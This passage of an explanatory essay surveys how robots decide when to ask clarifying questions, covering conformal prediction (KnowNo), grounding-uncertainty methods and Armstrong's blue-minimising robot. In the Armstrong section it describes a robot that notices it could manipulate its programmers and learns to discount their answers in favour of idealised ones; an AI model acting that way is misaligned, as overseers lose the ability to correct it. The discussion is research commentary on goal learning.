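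Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked for help. A method that used the same scores without conformal prediction had to ask for help in 81% of cases to do equally well, while KnowNo asked in 67%. But the robot using KnowNo completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

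A target of 85% would also be too low for the penalties used earlier. If every failure meant moving the wrong object, the average result would be 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, before counting the penalty for asking questions. The robot would need an error rate below about 9% to do better than one that does nothing.

### Which object is this, and which one did she want?

In Ren and colleagues' main example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot can identify both bowls, but the request doesn't specify which one the person meant. In the running example, the robot knows the owner meant the mug but may not know which object is the mug. A better view can resolve that uncertainty, but it can't show which bowl the person meant.

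KnowNo handles uncertainty about what the person wants. Ren and colleagues say its main limitation is that its guarantee assumes the text describes the objects correctly. If the vision system has swapped the labels of the mug and the bowl, a request for the red mug looks unambiguous to the robot. Even if the robot asked, "The mug or the bowl?", the person would say "the mug" and the robot would move the bowl.

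The wording of a question therefore matters. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the left object is the mug and the right one the bowl, and 90% sure that it heard "mug" and not "bowl". The left object is the requested one if the robot is right about both or wrong about both, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Acting at that confidence is worth −0.98. If the owner confirms that she said "mug", the robot's confidence rises only to 90%, and acting is still worth −0.1. If the robot instead points at the left object and asks, "This one?", her answer removes both doubts.

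Some recent work focuses on uncertainty about the request. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands. Clarifying questions made their results more consistent and closer to what people in a user study had intended, but the system has not yet controlled a robot in the real world. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a method for choosing questions that are efficient and easy to answer, using features such as an object's colour, shape and material. If four cups are equally likely and two are red, asking "Is it red?" always leaves two candidates, whereas asking about one particular cup leaves three candidates in three cases out of four.

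### Systems that came after KnowNo

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system draws several possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts how each would turn out, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model scores these descriptions along with the option "none of the above". The system then uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the demonstration. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that rely on the vision-language model's uncalibrated scores.

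Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, address the assumption that the robot has identified the objects correctly. In one of their examples, a robot would hand over disinfectant when someone asks for hairspray. They argue that a model's own confidence is a poor guide to such errors, because it comes from the same network that made them. Instead, their method estimates the chance of an error for each object by searching a labelled set of images for similar requests and similar-looking objects, then checking how often the model was right about those.

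Suppose that 20% of the similar objects were what the person had asked for. The model accepted 90% of those, but it also accepted 15% of the others. When the model accepts a new object of this kind, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = 0.6$$

The method also separates two reasons for doubt. There may be many similar examples on which the model often failed, or there may be hardly any similar examples.

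In a standard test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the method barely changed how often a model called Molmo chose correctly, from 78.3% to 79.6%. But a score for ranking right objects above wrong ones rose from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100, so the method mostly improved the estimate of when to trust Molmo. When the labelled examples came from a different image collection, made for robot grasping, the ranking score was 69.3, no better than without the method. As with KnowNo, the benefit depends on labelled cases that resemble the new ones.

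Zhang and colleagues then used these estimates on a physical robot that could grasp an object, move an obstacle, ask an open question, or ask whether a particular object was the right one. One version planned up to three steps ahead, scoring 5 points for grasping a requested object, −5 for grasping a wrong one and −2 for any question. If a question would identify the right object with certainty, the robot should grasp without asking once it is more than 80% confident. This threshold is lower than the 99% in the earlier example because the penalty for asking is larger relative to the penalty for a mistake. When the robot sees the same scene repeatedly, it averages the estimates to avoid counting correlated views as separate evidence.

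In 70 trials with requests such as "pick all medical objects", the versions that estimated uncertainty did significantly better than GPT-5.1 controlling the robot by itself. Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception software did not help. It typically failed by choosing the wrong object without first asking a question or clearing the view.

### Binding an instruction to one object

Many current systems choose one object without estimating how likely it is to be the right one. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* compares about five photographs of the owner's cup with the cups in the scene, and each photograph counts as one vote for the cup it most resembles. The system tints the cup with the most votes, changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup", and tracks the tinted cup from frame to frame.

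Highlighting the owner's object in the camera views works much better than identifying it through text. On a physical arm choosing among three similar objects, highlighting raised success from 30%, about the rate for guessing, to 80%. Methods that expressed the owner's object through text reached at most 45%. When the robot also had to put the object somewhere, success rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. In about half of the remaining failures on the physical arm, the highlights in different camera views disagreed. In the rest, the system found the right object but the arm failed to complete the task.

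Some of these failures begin with signs of doubt that could prompt the system to ask a question. A vote of three to two is weaker evidence than a vote of five to none, and two cameras that highlight different cups can't both be right. The system doesn't ask in either case. If two cups tie, it takes the one with the higher average similarity. The vote produces a winner whenever any cup is in view, even if the owner's cup is in another room.

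Robot models without such a matching step may not detect that an object is missing. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 with the requested grocery absent. The models often picked up the item that was there instead, in many cases in more than 75% of trials. The paper attributes this to training data with few or no examples where the robot should leave an object alone.

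FIT-MAC, the monitor from Li and colleagues, searches the scene again if its confidence in the chosen object falls below a threshold or if the object no longer fits the scene or the instruction. If several objects fit the instruction, it gives priority to the one closest to the gripper. This rule is reasonable for grasping, but distance from the gripper doesn't indicate which object the owner meant, and the monitor's responses don't include asking her.

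Searching again also explains only a small part of the monitor's benefit. Removing that step lowered the average success rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 24 for removing the routines that correct a failed grasp or placement. When the experimenters changed the instructions in one set of tasks about spatial relations, the monitor intervened in 90.6% of attempts, but the robot succeeded in only 37.8%.

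### Armstrong's robot that asks about its goal

Unlike the robot discussed so far, Stuart Armstrong's version of the blue-minimizing robot doesn't know what kind of thing its owner wants. In *The blue minimising robot and model splintering*, a surgical robot starts by blasting anything of a certain shade of blue, because its training rewarded that. It then learns that the blue things are mostly dyed cancer cells, but that some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells are not, and some dye floats freely. The robot also gets less reward when it blasts too hard. It concludes that its reward may be a rough approximation of destroying cancer cells, and asks its programmers what its goal really is.

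Armstrong stresses that a robot trained by reinforcement learning would not do this by itself, so its designers would have to build the behaviour in. He divides it into seven stages:

1. The robot detects that its stated goal correlates with other plausible goals.
2. It becomes more cautious, or asks which goal people want.
3. It repeats the first two stages as often as necessary.
4. It detects that people's answers can be wrong and that it could manipulate them.
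5. It combines real answers with the answers that idealised, less biased programmers would give, and uses both to extend its goal to new situations.
6. Once it can predict people's answers completely, it stays somewhat cautious permanently.
7. It extends its goal without help, using its original program and what it has learned about extending goals.

While the robot in the story is unsure, it destroys cancer cells, blue cells and blue dye, but is careful not to blast too hard. This serves every candidate goal to some extent, but it also kills healthy blue cells. If hitting a wrong target is ten times as bad as hitting a right one is good, it would be safer to shoot only blue cancer cells, which are targets under both main candidate goals, and ask about the rest.

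Steven Byrnes, who discusses his work on AI that learns like a brain in Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, commented on Armstrong's story. He expected a capable learning system to notice, more or less by default, that blue and cancer don't match perfectly, and he thought caution was feasible. But having the robot ask its programmer seemed very hard to him. The robot's concepts would be abstract statistical patterns, which are difficult to show to a programmer in a form she could judge. He also saw no principled way to decide when the robot should ask, and too strict a rule would make it much less useful.

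The calculation at the start of this section only partly answers the second objection. It gives a rule for deciding when to ask, provided the robot can list the candidates, assign them probabilities and estimate how bad each mistake would be. Conformal prediction doesn't need accurate probabilities, but it does need labelled cases that resemble the new one. If a robot has just discovered that "blue" and "cancerous" don't always apply to the same objects, its labelled cases may not cover the situation.

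Byrnes was also confused by the later stages. He had pictured the robot offering its programmers a list of possible goals and treating their choice as final. Armstrong's robot instead learns to discount their answers when it detects a bias. Another commenter asked why the robot would care about the idealised goal rather than its reward. Armstrong replied that it is easy to program an AI that cares little about its reward signal, but difficult to make it disregard the signal in a way that fits what people want. He later called the approach "concept extrapolation", the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

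### Mistakes that never prompt a question

Under each of these methods, the robot asks only if there is some sign of doubt. Suppose the kitchen robot has swapped the labels and is 99.9% sure that the bowl is the mug. It calculates that acting is worth 0.989 and asking 0.9, so it moves the bowl and loses 10 points. The calculation is correct for that probability, so a world goal doesn't prevent the mistake.

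A conformal guarantee can hold even when a robot repeatedly misidentifies an object and fails without asking for help. Suppose a robot works in 1,000 kitchens, 30 of which contain a bowl that its vision system always mistakes for the mug with high confidence. In those 30, the prediction set contains only the wrong option, so the robot fails every time without asking. If it succeeds in the other 970, its success rate is 97%, above a target of 95%. A designer could calibrate the robot separately for kitchens with such bowls, but only after someone had recognised that the bowls were a problem.

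Zhang and colleagues' method can catch some confident errors because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence. If the labelled images include red bowls that the model took for mugs, the search may find them and lower the estimate. If they include nothing similar, the robot's uncertainty also rises. But if the bowl looks most like mugs that the model identified correctly, the estimate stays high and the robot still doesn't ask. Someone then has to notice the bowl in the sink and add it to the labelled images.
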